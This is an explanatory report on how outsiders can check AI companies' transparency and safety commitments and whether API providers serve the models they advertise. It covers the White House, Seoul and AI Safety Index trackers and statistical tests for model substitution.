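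Another precedent is an audit of facial recognition systems, which found that three companies' systems performed unequally across demographic groups. A year later, those companies had narrowed the gaps, while two companies that had not been audited before still had large ones.

The transparency index does not show the same pattern. In 2024, the six developers new to the index averaged 57.5, about a point less than the eight that had been scored before. Previous scoring therefore gave companies little visible advantage, although the newcomers could have prepared by reading the published 2023 indicators. The request for a report probably affected scores more than previous scoring did.

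Companies give several reasons for withholding information. In 2025, Anthropic said for 27 of the 100 indicators that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in it, and that there is no standard method for reporting environmental effects. Developers also lack some information themselves, because only the businesses that use their models know how those businesses' customers use them.

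Legal risk is probably another reason. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

IBM's score of 95 shows that one company can disclose nearly everything on the list. It is weaker evidence that the largest developers could do the same without losing much, because they may have more valuable secrets. The developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power also disclose the least about how much they used.

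Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on companies to publish how much computing power they used to train each model, a figure they already know. Ritchie notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently promised that the company would be "extremely transparent". In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used for their final training run.

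Google says competitors could work out its methods by combining the computing power figure with the model's size, design and training data. This is a reasonable argument against publishing all of these together, but a weaker one against publishing the computing power alone.

No 2026 edition of the index had appeared by early December 2026. The 2025 paper came out in a journal in 2026, so it can be mistaken for a newer edition. Its scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. Wan and colleagues expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

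## Can outsiders tell whether companies keep their safety promises?

Outsiders can usually tell when a company promised to publish something and did not. For promises about internal conduct, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, public information mostly shows whether the company has described what it does. Trackers often combine both kinds of promise in one score, so a low score can mean that a company broke its promises or only that it did not disclose what it did.

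### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on those commitments, for a total of 480 judgements.

The scores were based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not on leaks, news reports or outside analysis. A company earned a point for each indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The method is adapted from the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

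Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. The whole group then discussed the other 117. The scorers of the 2025 transparency index agreed more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores also varied widely by commitment:

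| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

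The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself helped them earn up to two of the 30 points, or about 7 percentage points, because the forum lets companies share information about risks. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as better conduct or more thorough documentation.

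### Why the version matters

Different versions of the study give different overall averages: 52% on the journal's web page, 54% in the published paper's abstract, and 53% in the abstract of a revised copy. The best-supported figure is 53%, because the published paper's results section gives 53.3%, and the individual scores in the revised copy add up to 256 out of 480 points, which is also 53.3%.

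The average score for securing model weights is 17% in the abstracts, with 11 companies on zero, but 22.9% in the published results section. The difference comes from how Palantir was scored on the three weight-security indicators. In the scores behind the lower average, it gets no points. In those behind the higher average, it gets all three by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. This raises the total from 8 points out of 48 to 11 and leaves 10 companies on zero.

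Leaving Palantir out would be fairer than either choice, since a company can't keep or break a promise to protect something it doesn't have. The average for the other 15 companies is 18% (8 / 45).

Default points also raise the overall average. The eight companies with no models that produce audio or images all got full marks on the four indicators for marking such content. Without those 32 points and Palantir's three, the average falls from 53% to about 50% (221 / 445).

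Someone who cites "the White House study" without naming the version could accurately quote any of three overall averages, or either of two averages for weight security.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the company may still have kept it without saying so, and that companies did not promise to publish most of this information.

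Some companies got zeros for safeguards they may have had, because the researchers found no clear public evidence of them. Nvidia, for example, sells security services to its customers, but the researchers found no clear statement that it uses the same measures to protect its own models. They also found no evidence that OpenAI had a programme to detect insider threats, so OpenAI got no point for one.

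For other indicators, the researchers found relevant documents but judged them insufficient. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund to improve public understanding of AI, but OpenAI got no point for it because the description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. A more generous scorer could reasonably have given the point.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Other companies might have shared information privately, and some might not have been free to disclose it.

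### Putting bounds on compliance

One way to handle the zeros is to treat them as missing data. If a company has kept K promises out of N, and outsiders have positive evidence that it broke B of them, its true compliance lies between these limits:

lower bound = K / N

upper bound = (N − B) / N

Apple has four points and 26 zeros. If nothing is known about those 26, Apple could have kept anywhere from 13% (4 of 30) to 100% of its promises. Evidence of a breach would lower the upper bound. For example, if court documents showed that Apple had broken three of the promises, it could have kept at most 27 of 30, or 90%.

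The public reporting indicators allow a tighter estimate. Here the companies promised to publish, so a missing document is itself evidence of a breach. Apple earned only one of the seven points for public reporting. If the other six count as broken promises, its upper bound falls to 80% (24 / 30). The same calculation for other companies gives:

| | Points | All zeros treated as unknown | Zeros on public reporting treated as breaches |
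|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 of 30 | 83–100% | 83–93% |
| Meta | 20 of 30 | 67–100% | 67–93% |
| Apple | 4 of 30 | 13–100% | 13–80% |
| All 16 companies | 256 of 480 | 53–100% | 53–92% |

If we treat every zero as unknown, Apple might have kept more of its promises than OpenAI. In the last column, Apple's maximum is below OpenAI's minimum, so OpenAI ranks higher whatever Apple did in private. But the margin is only one point, so the two ranges would touch if the researchers overlooked one Apple document. Meta's range overlaps with OpenAI's in both columns, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two kept more promises.

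The lower bounds depend on companies' statements being true. Two of Apple's four points are fairly secure, because outsiders can confirm that it joined a government consortium and published an account of its model's capabilities. OpenAI's lower bound is less certain. Two of its points are for internal security measures, including a service called AccessManager that controls who can access the model weights, and a third is for internal red-teaming. Without credit for these three, OpenAI's lower bound would fall from 83% to 73%.

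### Do companies owe the public evidence?

Wang and colleagues defend their scoring on the grounds that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. One stated purpose of the commitments was to earn public trust. If a company benefits from announcing a promise, it is reasonable to expect the company to show that it has kept that promise.

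This is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof. It supports giving Apple a low mark for accountability, but it does not make 13% a good estimate of the share of its promises that Apple kept.

Security is the hardest case, because a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help someone steal them. But at least one company other than Palantir earned each of the three weight-security points. Anthropic, for instance, said it had a programme for insider risk. Other companies could probably disclose that much without making theft easier.

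Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report on their compliance, for example by publishing after six months what they did to meet each promise. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions. Such a page makes checking easier, but the company writes it, and the researchers rejected some companies' own claims of compliance. Meta, for example, counted its public documents as information sharing, but the study gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public.

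### Vague promises

Some of the White House promises are worded too loosely for outsiders to settle whether a company kept them, even with full access to the company. For the commitment to "protect children", Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment.

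The promise to reward people who report flaws caused a similar problem. In 2024, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that a reward programme could arguably meet the promise even if it excluded many problems with the models. The programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

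Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, contrary to the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point because they read its documents as saying that it had expanded the programme to cover such problems. The document they cite dates from 2023, before Stein-Perlman's criticism, so a later change of policy does not obviously explain the disagreement. Careful outsiders can reach opposite conclusions about a programme even when its rules are public.

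When a company publishes nothing about a safety test, a journalist can sometimes find out whether the company ran it by asking. The commitments list a model's ability to copy itself among the risks that testing should cover. Stein-Perlman said Meta did not appear to test for this. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not specifically test for it, but that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

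If that counts as a breach, Meta's upper bound falls from 93% to 90%. Meta could reply that it promised only to "give significant attention" to the risk, and that testing for a precursor was enough. Either way, Meta's answer is more informative than the zero Wang and colleagues gave it for the range of risks its testing covered, since they did not use news reports.

People can also dispute which models a promise covers. The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, while the version for later signatories covered models more powerful than the company's own best at the time. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as released without a model card and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as released without a safety report. To show that either release broke the commitment, a critic would also have to show that the model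 was powerful enough to be covered.

### Trackers that grade companies

Three other trackers rely more on the judgement of the people doing the grading.

The Seoul Commitment Tracker covers promises that sixteen companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to explain, by the next summit in February 2025, how it would test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it would do if those models became too dangerous. In the tracker, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the resulting policies and, where it had evidence, how companies were carrying them out.

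The Midas Project found that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one part of the safety promise. This finding puts a company that published a policy with one part missing in the same group as one that published nothing. The Midas Project also credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by models.

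The broadest of the three is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), last updated in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute also surveys the companies to fill gaps in the public record.

Not answering the survey therefore has no fixed effect on a company's score in the index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five companies completed the survey and four did not: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Those four have the lowest scores, but taking part did not guarantee a good one. Z.ai responded and scored 0.88 on a scale where an A is 4, only 0.01 more than Alibaba.

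The letter grades make small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the value of a C+. If the six areas count equally, OpenAI would have needed about three of the experts' 42 grades to be one step higher, such as C+ instead of C, to keep its C+.

The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Axios notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel with different views might have weighed the same evidence differently, though that does not make the grades wrong.

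AI Lab Watch was mainly Stein-Perlman's work. It scores companies on what Stein-Perlman thinks they should do, whether or not they have promised to do it. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* explains that its list of actual promises is separate from the scorecard. It also argues that companies should announce good actions and, where relevant, demonstrate them.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman writes, "I don’t feel great about the numbers", and describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. One reader objected to scores "based on guesswork" and asked what 37% or 100% would mean. The question is fair, because readers would expect a percentage to come from counting something, and these figures summarise one expert's opinion.

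| | White House study | Seoul tracker | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it grades | Promises | Promises | Safety practices | Recommended actions |
| Silence | Scores zero | A missing policy counts as a failure | Experts decide, and companies can answer a survey | Companies should announce and demonstrate good actions |
| Vague wording | Researchers wrote a criterion for each indicator | Graders judge the quality of the policy | Experts decide | Less important, because the author sets the standard |
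| Who judges | Two researchers, then a group | The Midas Project | Seven experts, with individual grades secret | Mainly one researcher |

The White House study is the easiest of the four to challenge because it includes a reason for each score. The AI Safety Index can reflect things that a yes-or-no indicator misses, but outsiders cannot recalculate its grades.

### Do the trackers agree?

They mostly agree on which companies lead but disagree considerably about the others. The table includes two of AI Lab Watch's categories, taken from a July 2025 copy of its scorecard (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

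| Company | White House study, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch: sharing risk information | AI Lab Watch: planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | 35% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | 32% | 0% |
| Google | 77% | C | 13% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 73% | – | 0% | 1% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | – | F | 28% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | – | F | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | – | F | – | – |

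Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank above Meta in both the White House study and the AI Safety Index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the graders rely on many of the same company documents. A company that exaggerates its safety work in a system card could raise its score in every tracker at once.

Microsoft's results differ because the trackers measure different things. It did well in the White House study, which gives points for reporting what a model can do and for teaching people to use AI. It scored almost nothing in AI Lab Watch's planning category, which is based on whether a company is preparing for dangerous capabilities to appear soon.

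The disagreement about xAI is harder to explain. AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% for sharing risk information, more than twice Google's score. A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for information sharing and Google a B-. The companies may have changed in that time, or the two trackers may define information sharing differently.

A low grade also doesn't always mean a company broke a promise. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen original signatories in Seoul, so the F it received for its safety framework reflects what the experts think a company should do. Mistral, which did sign, received the same grade.

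### When the promise changes

Companies can also rewrite their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Suppose a company promises in 2025 to pause if a model passes a certain danger threshold. In 2026 it adds the condition that competitors must pause too, which they do not. Whether it has broken its promise depends on the order of events and on which version the outsider uses:

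| What happened | Judged by the policy in force | Judged by the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| The company changed the policy, then a model passed the threshold and work continued | Kept | Broken |
| A model passed the threshold and work continued, then the company changed the policy | Broken | Broken |
| The company changed the policy, and no model has passed the threshold | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

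Someone who checks only the latest policy would miss the breach in the second row and the retreats from earlier promises in the other two. Archived copies can show that a policy was rewritten, as they do for model cards, but an outsider also needs to know when the event that should have triggered the promise happened. That date often isn't public, because only the company knows when an internal model first passed a threshold.

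The institute found that companies have weakened their pledges. This does not show that any of them continued working after crossing an old threshold, which would be a more serious charge that outsiders could rarely prove.

Anthropic has often changed its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned wiki page, lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. The second, from October 2024, moved towards qualitative thresholds, which are harder for outsiders to check because whether a model gives an attacker "substantial" help is more open to dispute than a test score. Version 3.0 was out by June 2026, and the Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing.

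A company can reasonably revise such a policy because it has learned more about the risks, or because pausing alone may achieve little if less careful rivals continue. The index's reviewers call the changes "moving goalposts". Revising a policy openly is better than breaching it secretly, but a promise gives the public little assurance if the company can withdraw it just before keeping it becomes difficult.

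Missed deadlines also need a separate record. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names twelve companies with published policies. Ten of them were among the sixteen that signed in Seoul. The six signatories not listed are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. METR also gives the dates of publication and later updates, which are needed to tell who was late.

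### Did Mistral break its promise?

The French AI developer Mistral signed the Seoul commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the signatories agreed to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and for reducing those risks.

In February 2025, the Midas Project named Mistral among the companies that had fallen short. METR's list includes no policy from Mistral. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute scored Mistral 0.33, the lowest of the nine companies, and recommended that it publish a full safety framework. Three organisations had therefore looked for the document, and none reported finding a complete one. They may all have searched the same websites, but that matters less than it would for a claim about internal conduct, because a policy that nobody can find has not served its purpose.

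Mistral responded to the index as a whole. It told Axios that the approach penalises open models, because businesses that use them can adjust them and add the safety controls they need. It also warned against letting a few companies privately decide what is safe for everyone else.

The complaint has some merit as a criticism of the index. Developers best known for downloadable models fill four of the five lowest places. The experts may undervalue openness, or these companies may do less safety work or disclose less of it.

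But the reply doesn't address the accusation about Seoul, because a developer can release a model openly and still publish how it tests for severe risks beforehand. Meta, which has released many downloadable models, is on METR's list. The case for testing before release is arguably stronger for open models, because a company can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Mistral would have a better defence if it could show that its models were not advanced enough for the commitments to apply, or that documents it had already published met the requirements. Unless it can show one of these, the public evidence supports the conclusion that by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline, Mistral had not published the policy it promised. The evidence does not show whether Mistral privately tests its models for severe risks.

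## Can API queries show which model is served and whether it has changed?

API queries can show that two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. This is often enough to catch a provider serving a quite different model under the advertised name. This method works less well when the substitute is an older version or a compressed copy of the same model, and it does not show why the replies differ.

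An endpoint is one provider's served version of a named model. To check which model an endpoint serves, outside researchers compare its replies with those of a trusted reference, which can be a copy they run themselves if the model's weights are downloadable. To check whether the endpoint has changed, they compare its current replies with its earlier ones, so someone must have saved replies from before the change.

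Simpler checks, such as asking a model what it is or looking for identical replies, are unreliable. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, 500 times each. The replies gave at most the model's family name and developer, and direct questions about size or compression got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. They also sent 100 queries, with random word choice turned off, to several providers and to their own copies of two models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

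### How a two-sample test works

An auditor collects two samples of replies and starts from the null hypothesis that both come from the same source. The auditor then measures the distance between the samples and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a distance at least that large. If that probability is below the intended false-alarm rate, usually 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size.

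For a refusal rate, the distance is just the difference between two percentages. The number of prompts needed on each date is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. If the refusal rate rises from 5% to 10%, this gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

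An auditor therefore needs about 430 prompts on each date, or 860 in total. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 8,000 on each date.

The prompts must also be independent. Sending 43 prompts ten times each produces 430 replies, but these contain much less information than replies to 430 different prompts, because a model tends to respond similarly each time it receives the same prompt. An auditor who uses the same prompts on both dates can compare the results prompt by prompt, which usually reduces the number of prompts needed.

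Repeated testing produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests an unchanged endpoint every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three a year.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of the two models behind ChatGPT. These are some of the results from the revised version of their paper:

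| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as given | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the study showed a change in behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers saw in it. For instance, the June version of GPT-4 had started to add explanatory text around its code. The study checked whether the whole output would run, not whether the code was correct.

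They also pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original mathematics test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. By their account, both versions were about equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revision, and the results largely support the objection. In June, GPT-4 was labeling almost every number composite, so its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on primes and rose from 70.4% to 99.8% on composites.

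The 70.4% suggests that the March version was doing more than guessing "prime", but the revised test was easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. More than half of the composite numbers in its range are even and so easy to spot, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues examined eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor quote an answer in which the model lists the possible factors and then calls the number prime without trying any.

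Both sides agree that GPT-4's behaviour changed. Although it was prompted to think step by step, its average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to about four. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change like this can break software built on the model, even if the model still has the capability. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether these models are getting better or worse.

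OpenAI offered the March and June versions at the same time under separate names, so the study did not uncover a secret change. Detecting an unannounced change or an undisclosed substitute requires a test that does not depend on one task.

### Testing providers of open models

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that compares whole replies. It measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the samples is then:

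distance = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the endpoint's sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose two reference replies match in 20 positions on average, two endpoint replies match in 22, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply match in 17. The distance is 20 + 22 − (2 × 17) = 8. If both samples came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero.

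To test whether a distance of 8 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two samples 1,000 times and recalculate the distance each time. If 12 shuffles give a distance of 8 or more, the p-value is 1.2%, and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models with known alterations. Some had compressed weights, which are stored less precisely to save memory and money. Others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4%.

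They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, comparing them with the weights that Meta had released. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the research before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the method, but they can't retest the endpoints as they were in 2024.

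A provider can make detection harder by using a substitute model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from large Llama models with replies from compressed versions of them. When the compressed versions supplied a fifth of the replies, the power of Gao and colleagues' test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to get more information from each paid query. Their test has four steps:

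1. Send a prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to a local copy of the claimed model.
2. Score every reply by how far down the local model's list of likely next words its words come, on average.
3. Find where the endpoint's score ranks among the 100 local scores.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and check whether the ranks are evenly spread.

If the endpoint serves the same model, its replies should be spread evenly across the ranks, with about a tenth in each tenth. If the ranks bunch together, that is evidence of a difference.

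Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from the substitute model from none to all, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. For a version of Gemma compressed to 4 bits per weight, their test had an average power of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the test by Gao and colleagues. For Llama, the two tests were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither test could reliably detect Gemma or Mistral models compressed to 8 bits, for which average power was below 0.1.

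Failing to detect an 8-bit version of a model may matter little for answer quality. Cai and colleagues found that a large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark at full precision and 77.8% when compressed to 8 bits. A smaller Llama model lost more on a mathematics test, falling from about 20% to 15%. A customer who paid for full precision might object even if the scores were identical.

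### Why honest providers can fail

An honest provider's replies can differ from the reference because of choices it disclosed or didn't think to mention. It may use a different temperature setting, discourage the model from repeating words, add a default system prompt, or compress the weights. Some customers would call undisclosed compression dishonest, so an auditor has to decide which differences are acceptable before testing for the rest.

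Even with identical weights and settings, a model's output can vary with the hardware and software that run it. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change how it rounds numbers. When two next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites research that traces much of the variation between identical requests to batch size.

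The program that runs the model can have a similar effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) surveys 200 such programs and identifies them as a source of variation that earlier evaluations did not document. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two such programs and finds that replies from a Qwen model typically began to diverge around the 224th character.

These differences do not always cause a false alarm. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics chip, their test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, not far above the intended 5%. A trivial formatting difference had a much larger effect on the test by Gao and colleagues, which flagged Hugging Face's Mistral endpoint in every trial because the replies lacked a leading space. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

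*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate such differences. Most settings an honest provider might use somewhat raise or lower the probability of all its replies under the claimed model, while occasionally substituting another model adds a few replies that are very improbable. The test first adjusts for the overall shift by estimating a temperature that fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still very improbable.

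The alarm threshold comes from running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. In one version of the test, an endpoint fails if more than seven of its 200 replies are highly unusual.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 replies. On 26 endpoints that they classed as ordinary and honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069. They then simulated a provider that uses a substitute for 10% of requests. With 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The three exceptions all involved the previous release of the claimed model, as the results for Qwen3.8-27B show:

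| Substitute for 10% of replies | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Related model with a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Smaller model from the same family | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On long replies, the test's statistical power to detect the same older model was 0.69 or zero, depending on which provider served it. Detection can therefore depend as much on how a provider runs the substitute as on which substitute it uses.

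The low false-alarm rate depends on including the settings an honest provider might use. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, they flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits, because that endpoint apparently uses one. The 26 endpoints also exclude those that ignored the requested temperature, used heavily compressed weights or openly added a system prompt. One endpoint that added its own prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although nothing suggests that it served the wrong model.

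Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can make accusations unreliable if substitution is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints use a substitute model for a tenth of their replies, and a test with 69% power detects about 35 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, the test would also wrongly flag about 66 of the other 950, and only about a third of the accusations would be correct. With a rate of 0.5%, which is higher than the rate for most of the 26 endpoints, it would wrongly flag fewer than five, and about 88% of the accusations would be correct.

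A test that accepts a wider range of honest replies will also accept more dishonest ones, which reduces its power to detect substitution. When Mei and colleagues calibrated versions of the two earlier tests on the same range of honest settings, neither had any power against 10% substitution. Researchers who adapt rival methods may not get the best out of them, but they cannot avoid this trade-off.

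### Why closed models are harder to check

All of these tests of providers need a trustworthy copy of the claimed model. Only the developer has one for a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders have to use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. That lets them check a reseller but not the developer itself. If a developer quietly replaced a model, its own endpoint and an honest reseller's would change together, and the reseller would still pass the test.

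Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, test resellers with obscure factual questions. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. The test therefore uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers consistently and other models often answer differently. A consistent wrong answer works as well as a correct one. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane as 126°C.

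The auditor collects such questions from the official endpoint, then asks them again to measure how often the model's answers change. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different answer on 4.3% of 681 questions. To allow for uncertainty in that figure, the test assumes a true rate of up to about 6%. It flags a reseller if its answers differ from the official ones on more than about 8% of questions.

Fang and colleagues tested 155 substitutions among 16 models, each replacing the claimed model with one that was cheaper or in the same price tier, and detected all of them. They had no false alarms in 16 trials where the claimed model was the one served. Those 16 trials alone are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%, but another 28 trials in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, which lowers the limit to about 7%.

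They also tested five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. In 30 trials with the correct model, KBF gave no false alarms, while the test by Gao and colleagues gave 29 false alarms. That test assumes both sides use the same settings, so the result mainly shows how badly it can fail when the settings differ.

KBF does not detect some differences that customers may care about. It did not flag any of nine endpoints with compressed weights, so it is a poor tool for finding undisclosed compression. Partial substitution is also harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a budget substitute had to handle 15% to 34% of requests before the test detected it 95% of the time. For substitutes closer in quality to the claimed model, the range was 22% to 55%.

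In the field, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, which they do not name:

| Flagged endpoint | Disagreement with official answers | Official endpoint's disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, platform 5 | 47.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, platform 5 | 43.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, platform 1 | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| GLM-4.7, platform 2 | 17.4% | 4.6% |
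| Claude Sonnet 4.6, platform 1 | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, platform 11 | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, platform 2 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The evidence against these endpoints varies in strength. Fang and colleagues mark the last two as close to the threshold. The top two look much more like a different model. In a separate experiment with four models, a wrong model disagreed with the reference on 21% to 56% of such questions.

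Fang and colleagues audited 11 platforms and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which claimed to serve the two expensive Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them, and the more expensive version failed on one. This pattern would be expected if some resellers were substituting other models to save money, but Fang and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take further independent evidence.

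Other researchers have found similar problems with different methods. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. It uses the test by Gao and colleagues together with a method that identifies models from their replies. On mathematics and science questions, one service's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave replies that were statistically different from those of the official models. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

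A dishonest provider could also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones. Varied questions that resemble normal use make this harder, and both Zhu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues designed their tests with that in mind. Because it is still possible, a pass is weaker evidence than a clear failure.

### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

Researchers can use saved replies to check whether a closed model's official endpoint has changed, but not to prove which model it originally served. Cost has been the main obstacle to regular checks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes an earlier project that ran standard benchmarks on five APIs and stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

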